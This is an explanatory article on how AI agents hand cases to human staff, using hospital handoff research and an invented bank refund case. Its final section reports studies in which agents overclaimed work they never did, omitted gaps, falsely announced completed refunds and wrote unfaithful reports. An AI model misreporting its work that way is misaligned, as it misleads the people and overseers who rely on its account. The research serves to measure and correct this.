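# Designing handoffs from AI agents to people so that critical context survives escalation

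## What passes from an AI agent to a person in a handoff

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out a task by acting in other software. It looks up records, sends messages and changes settings, choosing each step based on the result of the last. Companies use agents to deal with customers, and programmers and scientists give them jobs that run for hours. Sometimes an agent can't finish a case because it lacks a tool or a piece of information. It also shouldn't finish a case if a rule reserves the decision for a person or the customer asks for a person.

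A *handoff* is the transfer of a case, and of responsibility for it, from one party to another. An *escalation* is a handoff from an AI agent to a person, the *receiver*, because the agent cannot or should not continue. Receivers usually work from a *handoff note*, the text or structured record that the agent writes for them. If the note leaves something out, they must find it again or do without it.

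Handoff failures predate AI. In *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover*, Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026) count handover among the most frequent sites of critical error in high-stakes work, citing failures in medicine, aviation, chemical processing and emergency response. An AI agent has an advantage over a nurse at the end of a shift because software can record everything the agent did. But that record is long, and the person taking over usually reads a short account of it.

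### How an agent works through a case

The agent works in a loop. The language model reads the case so far and produces either a message to the customer or a tool call, which is a structured instruction that another program carries out. The result of the tool call is added to the text the model reads, and the loop starts again. AWS's *Use agentic self-service*, part of the documentation for Amazon's call-centre product Connect, describes an agent that asks a caller with a hotel reservation what they want, looks up the booking and changes it in one conversation.

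The full record of this work, meaning the messages, tool calls and tool results, is called the *trajectory*. Anthropic's guide to testing agents, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the agent stops. An agent may end with the words "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. A difference between what the agent reports and the outcome can be small and easy to miss. In a study described in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), twelve employees of a large technology firm supervised an agent that operates a web browser. One participant read in the log that three items had been added to a food order and believed it, although the cart held only two.

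Consider an invented case. A customer writes to a bank's chat agent about two hotel charges of £640 each. The agent fetches the statement, finds both charges and freezes the card as a precaution. The amounts match and so does the hotel, so the agent infers that one charge is a duplicate. The statement does not show the merchant's reference numbers, however, and without them two separate bookings look just like one booking charged twice. The customer mentions a trip the next day. The agent then looks up the refund rules, finds that it may not issue this refund by itself, and escalates. The receiver needs six facts:

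1. Both charges appear on the customer's statement.
2. The agent has frozen the card.
3. The agent inferred that one charge is a duplicate without seeing the merchant's reference numbers, and the inference is 60% likely to be right.
4. Refunds above £500 need approval from the fraud team, and that approval is missing.
5. The customer travels tomorrow and has no other card.
6. Nobody has contacted the merchant.

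These facts differ in *provenance*, the record of where a statement came from. The bank's systems recorded the charges and the freeze, but only the customer reported the trip and the lack of another card. The agent inferred that there was a duplicate charge. If the bank refunded every customer in the same position, about four refunds in ten would be wrong.

The missing approval is a *blocker*, an unmet condition that forbids an action until someone meets it. Like the silence towards the merchant, it is something that has not happened, and a trajectory has no entry for a phone call that nobody made. An account that retells the events in order can therefore omit both facts without containing a false statement.

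### Why the receiver sees a compressed version

The bank could forward the whole trajectory, though the volume makes that impractical in longer jobs. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined 5,851 sessions in which programmers used coding agents. The median session had 59 actions, and the agent's closing report made a median of four claims. A chat about a hotel bill takes fewer steps, but the receiver also has less time, and the customer is often waiting. *Generative AI Synthesis of Automated Interactions into a Structured Agent Briefing*, a proposal on Google's research site, treats forwarding raw transcripts as a source of inefficiency. A second system would instead write a briefing, which could include a short summary, a diagnosis of what went wrong and a recommended next action.

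Even people who have the full record struggle with it. Participants in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found the agent's step-by-step log verbose and repetitive. Even with a person supervising, 16 of 31 attempts at three set tasks ended in a wrong result. The researchers say that a list of steps detailed enough to expose errors overwhelms the reader, while a summary of the process can hide errors in how the agent carried it out. For *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed twelve researchers and research engineers whose agents run from minutes to most of a day. All twelve had trouble working out what the agent had decided and why, and making sense of a run took them from half an hour to more than two hours.

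Both studies are small and neither looked at customer service, but one argument from Suh and colleagues still applies. They write that asking the agent for a summary or an explanation solves only part of the problem, because it works best for people who already know what they are looking for. A receiver at the bank may never ask whether anyone has called the hotel if nothing in the note gives them a reason to.

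The software between agent and receiver narrows the channel further. In the escalation tool of Twilio, a maker of communications software, the language model supplies one piece of text, the reason why the conversation needs a human. AWS gives a fuller example with four required fields:

- the customer's intent, in a brief phrase
- the customer's mood, as positive, neutral or frustrated
- a reason for the escalation, from a list of six categories
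- a summary of at most 500 characters, covering what the customer asked for, what the agent tried and why a person must take over

The example has a field for mood but none for blockers or doubts, although a builder can add fields. The receiver sees the summary only if the builder sets up the receiver's screen to display it, a step that AWS marks as optional.

Other products pass more. According to *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026), Microsoft's Copilot Studio transfers the conversation history with relevant variables, Salesforce's Agentforce keeps the whole email thread, and Intercom's Fin can add an AI-generated summary. A conversation history still contains less than a trajectory. It contains what the agent and the customer wrote to each other, so the result of a database query may appear only if the agent mentioned it.

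Suppose the bank's agent writes: "Two hotel charges of £640 appear on the customer's statement, and I have frozen the card. One charge is a duplicate. The customer is travelling soon and would like a quick refund." The note reads well and reports the charges and the freeze accurately, but it distorts or omits the other four facts. It states a 60% inference as certain. It describes a customer who leaves tomorrow with no other card as "travelling soon", so the receiver has no reason to worry about the freeze. It also omits that the refund has not been approved and that nobody has contacted the merchant, whose reference numbers would show whether the charge is a duplicate. A receiver who follows this note refunds £640 without approval, on an unchecked inference, and leaves the customer without a working card.

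A terse list of all six facts takes about 250 characters, half of what the AWS example allows, so lack of space does not explain the loss. The agent did all the work described in the note, so the note is not an *overclaim*, which is an agent's statement that it did work its own trajectory shows it did not do.

Whether the receiver can recover a lost fact depends on what else they can see. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026), a study of handoffs in office workflows, tests a hard case. Each task contains an unresolved blocker, such as a missing approval to share a file or other resource. The receiver gets the handoff text, the goal and a list of possible actions, but not the full policy record or the state of the approvals. A bank employee is better placed because they probably know the £500 rule from training, but they still can't know from training whether the fraud team has approved this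 particular refund.

### State, judgement and responsibility

A handoff has to transfer three things, and a note can transfer one without the others. The *state* of the case is what is true of it now, such as two charges, a frozen card and no approval. The *judgement* is the agent's assessment of that state, including what matters most, what is doubtful and what may happen next. *Responsibility* is the duty to act on the case from then on.

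State is the easiest to check, because the bank's records exist independently of the note. Judgement often has no such record. Bishop and colleagues observe that system logs are precise but cover only what someone has set them up to capture, whereas people's own accounts include intent and strategy but suffer from omissions and faulty memory. They collected handover reports from people who had worked on a task under time pressure and interruption. The reports contained much advice on how to do the task, which the researchers' measures of state did not count.

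Research on *situation awareness* explains why even a complete list of facts may leave a receiver unprepared. The human factors researcher Mica Endsley defined the term in 1995, and IEEE's *Situational Awareness* gives the definition as perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean and projecting how they are likely to develop. Bishop and colleagues give the example of a locked door, where a successor needs to know that the door is locked, that it blocks the way to the goal, and that a particular key will soon be necessary. At the bank, the receiver perceives that the card is frozen and that the customer travels tomorrow. The receiver then needs to comprehend that the customer, who has no other card, will be traveling without one that works, and to project that by tomorrow evening the customer may be unable to pay for a room. A note that lists every fact with equal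 weight leaves the receiver to work this out, and they may not do so in time.

*Common ground* is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that two people share and believe they share. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, argue that what a speaker says becomes part of it only once both people believe it has been understood well enough for the purpose at hand. The listener gives evidence of understanding, such as a nod, a fitting reply or continued attention. People look for more evidence when the exact content matters. In calls to British directory enquiries, customers repeated the telephone number back more than 70% of the time. In a letter or an email, the writer can revise the message before sending it and the reader can reread it, but the writer can't see when the reader looks puzzled.

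By this account, a handoff note needs a response from the receiver, but in many systems the agent presents the case and nothing follows. When an agent in Amazon Connect calls the escalation tool, the AI conversation ends, so the receiver cannot question the agent in that conversation. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* finds that Copilot Studio, Fin and Agentforce all support passing context, but finds no evidence in any of the three that the receiver has understood it. Letting the receiver question the agent would help, though perhaps less than hoped. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) reviews earlier research in which AI models asked for clarification less often than people do and left the person to do most of the work of reaching an understanding. The hospital format I-PASS includes the receiver's response as a *read-back*,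 in which the receiver restates the case in their own words.

Responsibility passes in a separate step. In *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed protocol for work that people and agents share, a person going off shift proposes a handoff that includes task summaries, the current status, the next action, blockers and the policy constraints in force. The system reassigns the tasks once the other person accepts. The call-centre flow in the AWS example has no comparable step in the handoff itself. It places the customer in a queue, and nobody works on the case until someone picks up. At the bank, the card stays frozen in the meantime.

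Accepting the case also means taking responsibility for asking the fraud team for approval, contacting the hotel, and deciding before tomorrow whether to lift the freeze or find the customer another way to pay. A receiver who thinks the case is a simple refund has not knowingly agreed to these duties and may lack the authority for some of them. The tasks in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* specify who can resolve each blocker, which actions remain forbidden, and what fallback is allowed. The receiver at the bank needs the same information about the refund, because the customer will leave tomorrow whether or not the fraud team has replied.

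## What hospital handoffs lose, and what has reduced the loss

Hospital doctors hand over their patients at every change of shift, and researchers have spent years recording, scoring and trying to improve these handoffs. The two doctors have advantages that the receiver at the bank lacks, since they share a profession and usually speak to each other, but they still lose much of the important information.

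### Senders overestimate what got through

In *Interns overestimate the effectiveness of their hand-off communication* (2010), Chang, Arora and colleagues tested whether doctors know what their colleagues have understood. They interviewed interns (first-year trainee doctors) at the University of Chicago's children's hospital. Conditions for handoffs there were good. An intern finishing a night shift spent 10 to 15 minutes with the doctor taking over, in a room set aside for handoffs, while more experienced doctors supervised (UChicago Medicine, *Communication often fumbled during patient hand-offs in hospital*, 2010).

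In one study, the outgoing intern predicted what the incoming intern would report as important about each patient, and why. The incoming intern then listed the most important things they had been told, with reasons. Both could consult the written handoff during the interview. The researchers held 52 interviews, 59% of those possible, covering 72 patients. Outgoing interns failed to communicate the most important item about a patient 60% of the time, although they believed they had. The interns also disagreed about the reasons behind 60% of the items. Both groups still rated the handoffs highly.

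The 60% figure includes both lost facts and lost judgement about which facts matter. An intern who remembered hearing about a problem but left it off the list because it seemed minor would also count as a failure.

Chang and colleagues attribute the result to egocentric thinking. Speakers judge how clear a message is by what they know, so they overestimate how much the listener has understood. A doctor who has watched a patient struggle for breath all night may mean "keep an eye on his breathing" as a warning, while a colleague who has just arrived may hear a routine request. Boaz Keysar, a psychologist on the team, said that high stakes increase such miscommunication, contrary to what one might expect. The study had no low-stakes group, so it couldn't test this claim.

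Listeners add to the problem. In Today's Hospitalist's *Problems with handoffs* (2011), Vineet Arora, a physician and co-author of the study, argues that listeners dislike uncertainty and fill gaps with their own story. They may also nod and keep eye contact without understanding. Clark and Brennan count a nod as evidence of understanding, but a weak one if people also nod when they don't understand.

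Receivers notice some handoff failures that senders miss. *Improving Transitions of Care* (Joint Commission Center for Transforming Healthcare, 2014) reports that when ten American hospitals and health systems measured their handoffs, receivers judged 37% of them unsuccessful and senders judged 21% unsuccessful. One complaint from receivers was that they had no chance to discuss the handoff with the sender.

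In Chicago, advice about what might happen next got across 69% of the time and tasks 65%, but plain facts only 38%. A likely reason is that the receiver can see from a task or a warning what the information is for. Arora adds that a task needs its reason as well. A receiver told only to check a patient's blood count doesn't know whether the worry is the white cells or the platelets, or what to do about the result.

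### What senders leave out

In 2004 Arora asked what went wrong on the ward after a poor handoff. She interviewed 26 of the 30 interns who worked in general medicine at the University of Chicago in two selected months. She asked them to describe specific events they had taken part in, a method that researchers first developed to study aviation accidents. The interns recalled 25 incidents in which a poor handoff had harmed a patient, or nearly had, and 21 "worst events" from the previous year.

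Arora and two other researchers sorted the causes into omitted content and failed process. *Omitted content* means that nobody passed on a fact the next doctor needed, such as an active medical problem, a treatment or a pending test. One intern took more than six calls about a patient whose blood pressure often exceeded 200, and learned only from the chart that this had been happening for two days. In five of the worst events, doctors resuscitated a patient who had a do-not-resuscitate order, because the written handoff did not mention it. *Failed process* means that the way the doctors communicated hindered the handoff. Some never spoke face to face, some left notes that the next doctor could not read, and in three incidents an extra doctor covered the hours after midnight, which added another handoff.

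The two causes need different fixes. A form with a required field for resuscitation orders would probably have prevented some of the omissions, but a form can't ensure that two doctors talk to each other. In 21 of the 25 incidents, the failure left the intern unsure how to treat the patient. Arora asked only about handoffs that had gone wrong, so her interviews describe the failures but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

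For a rate, researchers need senders who all hand over the same patients. Huber, Moyano and Blondon (2024), in *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*, used recordings from a simulated Friday evening at Geneva's university hospitals. Each of thirty physicians took over four patients, answered calls from a nurse, two of them about new patients, and then handed all six to a colleague. Three senior doctors had agreed on what each handoff ought to contain. The researchers calculated two shares:

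- *relevance*, the share of what the physician said that was on the experts' list
- *completeness*, the share of the experts' list that the physician said

A physician who mentions 28 things, including 10 of the 20 on the list, scores 36% for relevance and 50% for completeness. The actual averages were close, at 37.2% and 51.9%. Completeness ranged from 16% to 68% between physicians. Supervisors did no better than residents (doctors in specialist training), despite having an average of 6.5 more years of practice. Only two of the thirty physicians had ever received training in handoffs.

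These percentages depend on the experts' list, and other experts might have written a different one. The list contained no warnings about future problems for three of the eight cases. Some omissions look serious regardless of the list. For a patient with a rash and a suspected allergy, none of the physicians thought of stopping the ibuprofen. Of all the handoffs, 54% did not mention what might go wrong later, the kind of information that had survived best in Chicago.

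In *Completeness of the operating room to intensive care unit handover* (Dusse, Pütz and colleagues, 2021), an observer with a 55-item checklist followed 97 handovers in a German hospital and compared what the doctors said with the written record. The doctors reported complications during surgery in 94% of cases but long-term medication in only 6%. They always mentioned Parkinson's disease but never chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a common lung condition that can make it harder to take a patient off a ventilator. The researchers suggest that senders skip what is common or what the receiver can find in the file, which saves time if the receiver does look there.

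The length of the handover also mattered. Handovers shorter than two minutes conveyed 24% of the checklist, and those of two to three minutes conveyed 40%. Going beyond three minutes brought no statistically significant gain.

### How much harm handoffs cause

Articles often repeat the claim that handoffs cause 80% of serious medical errors. The claim goes back at least to October 2010, when the Joint Commission Center for Transforming Healthcare (2010) issued a press release announcing its project with the ten hospitals. The center, an affiliate of the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, wrote that an estimated 80% of serious medical errors "involve miscommunication between caregivers" during the transfer of patients, but it named no study.

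Later writers gradually turned the 80% figure from an estimate of how often miscommunication plays some part into a claim about cause. In publicity for a handoff study, carried by Medical Xpress (2014), 80% was the share of the most serious errors that "can be linked to communication between clinicians", with handoffs as the main example. Huber and colleagues (2024) wrote that ineffective handoffs are "responsible for" 80% of serious errors.

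The Joint Commission's *Reducing Handoff Communication Failures and Inequities in Healthcare* (2024) estimates that 67% of communication errors relate to handoffs, but this does not show how many medical errors are communication errors. PSNet's *Debunking the myth that the majority of medical errors are attributed to communication* (2019) summarises a review by Clapper and Ching, who found that communication errors were common in only 3 of 42 studies. The 80% figure does not justify a handoff system in a hospital or a bank. The case for better handoffs rests on trials that counted errors before and after a change.

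### The five elements of I-PASS

Most of those trials tested I-PASS, a format that Amy Starmer, Christopher Landrigan and colleagues developed at Boston Children's Hospital. The name stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by receiver. A young man who has had surgery for a broken shin bone, for example, may develop compartment syndrome, a dangerous build-up of pressure inside the leg.

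The sender begins with *illness severity*, usually by classifying the patient as stable, a "watcher" or unstable. The receiver therefore knows that the young man is a watcher before hearing any details. Doctors rarely begin this way on their own. In Geneva, 97% of handoffs opened with the patient's history, and about half ended with severity.

The *patient summary* covers the events that led to admission, the treatment so far, the current assessment and the plan. It takes up most of a handoff, and in Geneva it made up 72% of what the experts wanted and 73% of what the physicians said.

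The *action list* contains the tasks for the next shift, such as examining the leg every two hours. If there are no tasks, the sender must state that there is nothing to do, so that the receiver knows the list wasn't forgotten.

Under *situation awareness and contingency plans*, the sender tells the receiver what may happen and how to respond, often as "if this, then that". For example, if the young man's pain increases despite medication, the night doctor should call the surgeon immediately. A sender who expects no problems has to say so.

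In the *synthesis by receiver*, the receiver gives a read-back and then asks questions. The read-back can reveal to the sender a misunderstanding that a nod would hide. Doctors are least likely to supply this element unprompted. All thirty physicians in Geneva asked questions when they took over their patients, but only one summarised what they had heard, and only for one patient.

### The nine-hospital study

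The largest count of errors comes from *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014), by Starmer, Landrigan and colleagues. They introduced I-PASS on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada between January 2011 and May 2013. They counted errors at each hospital for six months, spent six months introducing the programme, then counted again for six months at the same time of year as the first count.

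A research nurse at each hospital reviewed the medical records and orders five days a week and collected reports from staff. Two physicians then classified each incident without knowing whether it came from before or after the change. They agreed on 70% of the incidents and settled the rest by discussion.

Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable adverse events, meaning errors that harmed a patient, fell 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. Each element the researchers looked for appeared more often in both written and spoken handoffs. Spoken handoffs took about as long as before, at 2.5 minutes per patient compared with 2.4.

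The averages hide large differences between the hospitals:

| Hospital | Errors per 100 admissions, before | Errors per 100 admissions, after | Statistically significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.0 | 29.8 | yes |
| 2 | 25.9 | 15.7 | yes |
| 3 | 56.3 | 39.8 | yes |
| 4 | 16.2 | 9.5 | yes |
| 5 | 22.1 | 26.0 | no |
| 6 | 14.4 | 10.3 | yes |
| 7 | 19.0 | 20.2 | no |
| 8 | 20.8 | 16.6 | no |
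| 9 | 10.8 | 7.9 | yes |

Hospitals 1 and 3 had by far the highest error rates at the start and account for about two thirds of the overall reduction. The rate rose slightly at hospitals 5 and 7, even though handoffs improved at all nine hospitals, and the researchers could not explain why. Medication errors, the most common type, did not fall significantly.

The researchers compared errors before and after hospitals adopted I-PASS, without randomly assigning some hospitals to use it and others to carry on as before. This comparison can show that errors fell when the programme arrived, but something else may have lowered them, since hospitals run many safety projects at once. The nurses who collected the data also knew which period they were in. A hospital that happened to have a bad half-year at the start would probably have improved anyway.

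Some of the evidence does point to the programme as the cause. The hospitals started at different times, so a single outside event would not easily explain the result. The rate of unpreventable adverse events stayed about the same (3.0 and 2.8 per 100), as expected if the programme prevented errors rather than changed how the nurses counted. The researchers consider the programme the most likely cause but say their design cannot prove it.

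Even if the programme caused the whole reduction, the five headings may not have, because they were only one of its seven parts. Residents also attended a two-hour workshop and a one-hour role-play session, and studied a computer module alone. Senior doctors were trained too, and used observation forms to give residents feedback. Posters and a logo promoted the change. Every hospital received all seven parts together, so the study cannot separate the effect of the headings from the effects of training and observation.

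An earlier study by the same group suggests that the training may matter. Errors on two Boston wards fell even further, from 33.8 to 18.3 per 100 admissions. That programme used a different format, called SIGNOUT?, and also moved handoffs to a quiet room and brought the whole team together for them.

### Later trials

Starmer and Landrigan's group later tested I-PASS in 32 hospitals of many kinds, with less financial and administrative support but with outside coaching. *Improved hospital 'handoffs' cut adverse events by almost half* (Fliesler, 2022) reports that adverse events fell by 47%. The share of complete written handoffs rose from 10% to 74%, and receivers gave a good synthesis 83% of the time, up from 31%. The study again compared results over time, and Starmer and Landrigan have founded a company that helps hospitals adopt I-PASS.

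Results from other groups are weaker. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) describes a version of the format adapted for orthopaedic surgery at two trauma centres and introduced by email, with a template in the medical record and regular reminders. In a sample of 705 written handoffs, eight of nine elements appeared more often 18 months later. The researchers found no significant difference in readmissions, infections, blood clots or delirium between 1,012 patients admitted before the change and 972 admitted after it. They note that their sample was small, that many things besides handoffs affect readmissions, and that their programme may have been too light. They also checked only whether an element was present, not whether it was accurate, so their method would count the bank agent's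 sentence "One charge is a duplicate" as a success.

In Argentina, researchers introduced the fuller programme, with workshops, simulation and feedback, in six children's intensive care units. The units switched over in random order, which guards against some of the weaknesses of a simple before-and-after comparison. Handoffs improved, but the rate of preventable adverse events was 60.4 per 1,000 days in hospital both before and after. The result is compatible with anything from a 26% reduction to a 34% increase. In a second randomised trial, in eight adult intensive care units, clinicians less often felt badly prepared for their shift, but patients' length of stay and time on a ventilator did not change. Intensive care staff tend to be careful already, so there may be fewer problems for a better handoff to prevent.

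*Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), rates the evidence that I-PASS reduces errors and harm as moderate. Nearly all of the favourable evidence comes from I-PASS's developers, and better-designed studies by other researchers more often found no clinical benefit. However, those studies mostly tracked outcomes such as length of stay, which respond less to changes in handoffs than direct error counts do.

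The review also describes a German trial that comes closer to testing the format alone. Doctors in seven intensive care wards used a handoff checklist on a tablet after only brief instructions. In the comparison periods, they used the same tablet with a checklist on topics such as vaccination and insurance. Deaths, length of stay and readmissions did not differ significantly, although patients had better organ-function scores in their first 24 hours when doctors used the handoff checklist. The checklist was not I-PASS, but the result gives little reason to expect headings alone to prevent much harm.

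### What carries over to an AI sender

Findings about receivers apply best to AI handoffs, because the receiver is a person in both settings. If people retain tasks and warnings better than plain facts, the bank's agent should turn the fact that the customer travels tomorrow into a task, such as "If the fraud team has not replied by 6 p.m., arrange another way for the customer to pay before they leave." The Chicago interns were talking to each other, though, and a bank employee reading a screen may retain different things.

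The hospital findings about senders apply less to AI agents. An agent does not get tired or rush to finish a shift, so it can write the last note of the day as carefully as the first. Software can also block a note that has an empty field, whereas hospitals needed workshops, observers and posters to get doctors to complete theirs. Requiring every field to be filled prevents many omissions but not errors, and it may even lead an agent to write something it has no basis for.

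Like the interns, the agent writes with the whole case in front of it for a reader who has seen none of it. The hospital studies show that a sender's confidence is poor evidence that a handoff worked, though they cannot show whether a language model misjudges its reader as an intern does. A bank that asks its agent to grade its own notes would be relying on the kind of judgement that the interns in Chicago got wrong.

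Training also works differently. Residents give handoffs at the end of one shift and receive them at the start of the next, so one workshop teaches them both roles. Handoffs at the bank go only from the agent to employees, so the bank has to instruct the agent and train the staff separately, and neither learns the difficulties of the other's role by doing it.

The largest gap is in the last element of I-PASS, which needs a sender who stays to listen. Interns in Chicago who found a hole in a handoff could look in the chart, visit the patient or track down the colleague. A receiver at the bank can open the account and ask the customer, but the agent's conversation may have ended with the escalation. If the bank has kept the trajectory, an employee can give it to a language model and ask questions about it. The answers could reveal that the agent never saw the merchant's reference numbers. But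 if the agent never recorded why it gave the inference a 60% chance of being right, the model could only guess the reason.

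## What AI agents leave out or misstate when they report their work

The interns in Chicago had done the work they described, but information was lost when they handed it over. A person who takes over from an AI agent first needs to know whether the agent did what it reports. Researchers can check this more exactly for an agent than for a doctor, because they can compare the agent's report with its trajectory, the record of its actions. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, whose users often keep and publish these records. A coding agent's closing report resembles a handoff note in that a person reads it to decide what to do next.

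### Reports of work the agent did not do

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, introduce a test called OverclaimBench. An agent has to read a large set of files and write a one-page report on them. There are five such jobs:

- auditing the security of a billing service (100 files)
- reviewing the set-up of a company's computing infrastructure (100 files)
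- deciding whether a payments service is ready for release (221 files)
- checking a collection of mathematical proofs (240 files)
- planning a software team's next round of work from its backlog (519 files)

The prompts are neutral and ask the agent to report how it scoped its review. Each of the commercial models can take in a full set of files at once, so those models do not skip files for lack of room.

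For the check, a program first finds the lines of text that occur in only one file. It then counts a file as touched if at least one of that file's unique lines appeared in the result of a tool call. Seeing only the file's name doesn't count. The measure still favours the agent, because one unique line is enough even for a long file.

Second, a language model compares the agent's final message and saved report with the list of files the agent did and did not touch. It sorts the incomplete reviews into overclaims (the agent claims to have read files it never opened), omissions (the agent does not mention the gap) and admissions (the agent mentions the gap). Smyth and colleagues call overclaims and omissions misleading. They repeated this judgement eight times for every incomplete review, and all eight verdicts agreed in 91% of cases.

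Twelve models did each job 20 times, except that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three jobs involving code. In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file untouched. The agent made an overclaim in 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, didn't mention the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in 19.6%. The first two groups, 80.4% in total, were misleading. The misleading share ranged from 59.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna.

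The misleading reports also differed by model. All 36 from Opus 5 contained a false claim, while 54 of the 62 from Grok-4.6 did not mention the gap. A bank that screened its agent's notes only for false statements would catch the false claims but miss the omissions.

In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened a single proof and reported that it had read all 240 in full. In another, GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service. This was true, but compiling a file doesn't require reading it, and GPT-5.6-terra never opened 85 of the modules. Some agents reported honestly. Opus 5 listed how many proofs it had read in each folder and called 113 unread ones "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

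To find out whether the gaps mattered, Smyth and colleagues had planted between one and four defects in each set of files, such as a fraud alarm whose response was switched off. Agents that overclaimed missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. Agents almost never reported a defect unless they had read all the lines that revealed it, and an agent that skips files is less likely to have read those lines. The false claim doesn't itself cause the miss, but it removes the reader's reason to look again.

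Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, partly because many were checking proofs, where defects were hard to spot. But their readers at least knew the search was incomplete.

Reading a file did not guarantee a correct report either. When the researchers gave a model a single file containing a flawed proof, it approved the proof in some runs. In those runs, the model had restated the flawed step in its correct form without noting the change, and reported that it had checked the argument line by line. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model recognised a familiar argument instead of checking the one in the file. An agent at the bank might similarly mistake two equal hotel charges for duplicates, because they look like the many double charges that are.

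### What happens when agents delegate

Some agents can pass parts of a job to *subagents*, which work separately and report back to the main agent. Smyth and colleagues tested the effect of using subagents in another 1,200 runs with six models, requiring them in half of the runs and prohibiting them in the other half.

Delegating to subagents improved the reviews. Agents touched 97.3% of the files on average, compared with 86.9% without subagents, and reported 69.6% of the planted defects, compared with 49.9%. Incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of these that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

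These results are compatible because delegation left far fewer reviews incomplete, which reduced misleading reports from 276 to 183. But when a delegating agent did leave a gap, it hardly ever mentioned it. Overclaims also fell from 60.5% to 50.3% of incomplete reviews, as agents more often left gaps unmentioned instead of making false claims. One possible reason is that the main agent knows the work only through its subagents' reports, so each delegation is itself a handoff. Anthropic has acknowledged that Opus 5 can relay its subagents' claims to users without verifying them.

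The rates in OverclaimBench come from long, tedious jobs. Smyth and colleagues chose large, scattered sets of files partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. An agent handling a chat about a hotel bill has fewer steps to skip. Still, the result shows that an agent's report can't be treated as proof that it did the work. Agents may misreport their work because training rewards reports that look complete.

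### False success in customer service

Customer-service agents also report work they haven't done. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, analysed 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. A program checked whether each conversation left the company's systems in the state the task required, and 1,730 did not. In 45% of the failed airline cases and 47% of the failed retail cases, the agent still claimed in its last message to have completed an action. One airline agent told a customer that it had processed a refund of $686, but the database had no record of it.

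The share was only 3% in the telecoms cases, where the simulated customer could check the state of the service independently. Advani suggests that this may suppress false claims. But only the telecoms cases had this feature, so the lower share could also be due to other differences between telecoms and the other two businesses.

A false report of success can prevent an escalation. If the bank's agent told the customer that the refund had gone through, it would have no reason to hand the case over, and no employee would see it until the customer complained. Advani counts a transfer to a human as an honest failure because the agent reports that it could not finish. Notes written for an escalation may therefore contain fewer claims of overall success than the messages in these studies. They can still misstate individual steps, which a receiver relies on to decide what remains to be done.

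### Unsupported claims in real use

Tests with set tasks cannot show how often agents misreport their work in ordinary use. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search the logs of 20,574 real coding sessions for objections by the programmer to something the agent had done. Of the 16,118 objections it found, 22.58% were about an agent's inaccurate account of its own work. Between February 2025 and April 2026, objections became rarer overall, but the share about misreporting grew. Part of that growth may be due to a change in which tools programmers used, because the paper found no statistically significant rise within either of the two types of tool it compared.

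Programmers usually had to catch the problem themselves. The logs rarely record how a problem was resolved, but where they do, the agent corrected itself without an objection only 3% of the time. A programmer can run the code and see that it fails, while the receiver at the bank has no equally quick way to check whether a charge is a duplicate.

Logs of objections leave out false claims that nobody noticed. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) therefore compared 435 reports from randomly chosen sessions with the records of the work before them. They counted a claim as unfaithful if it contradicted the record or went further than the record supported. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained two or more. The true figure for these reports may be higher, because the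 researchers could not settle some claims from the surviving records. All the sessions came from public software projects whose developers had agreed to log their work, so the rate may differ inside companies.

Yang and colleagues sorted a separate collection of 339 claims into four categories. A user had challenged each claim, and the agent had then admitted it was wrong or unsupported. The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some claims belong to more than one category. The last column applies each category to the invented bank case.

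| Category | Share of the 339 claims | Example from a coding session | Possible version at the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent updated one form and reported "All changes are in place", but other controls on the page still worked the old way. | "The refund is on its way", when the agent has only looked up the rules |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported that a list had grown from 6 tasks to 14. It had added four, which made ten. | "Three charges of £640", when the statement shows two |
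| Faulty explanations | 12.4% | The agent named one audio function as the cause of silent playback, though no test had singled it out. | "One charge is a duplicate" |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported a new version as "deployed and healthy", but the health check had examined the old one. | "The fraud team has approved this", when it approved an earlier refund |

"One charge is a duplicate" in the agent's note counts as a faulty explanation because it presents a guess about the cause as fact. A note can therefore be unfaithful by Yang and colleagues' definition without containing an overclaim.

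The 69.3% figure covers only claims that users noticed and agents admitted, so it may not hold for the 435 sampled reports. Users discover overstated success when they try the result, but they may not notice a wrong explanation until something depends on it.

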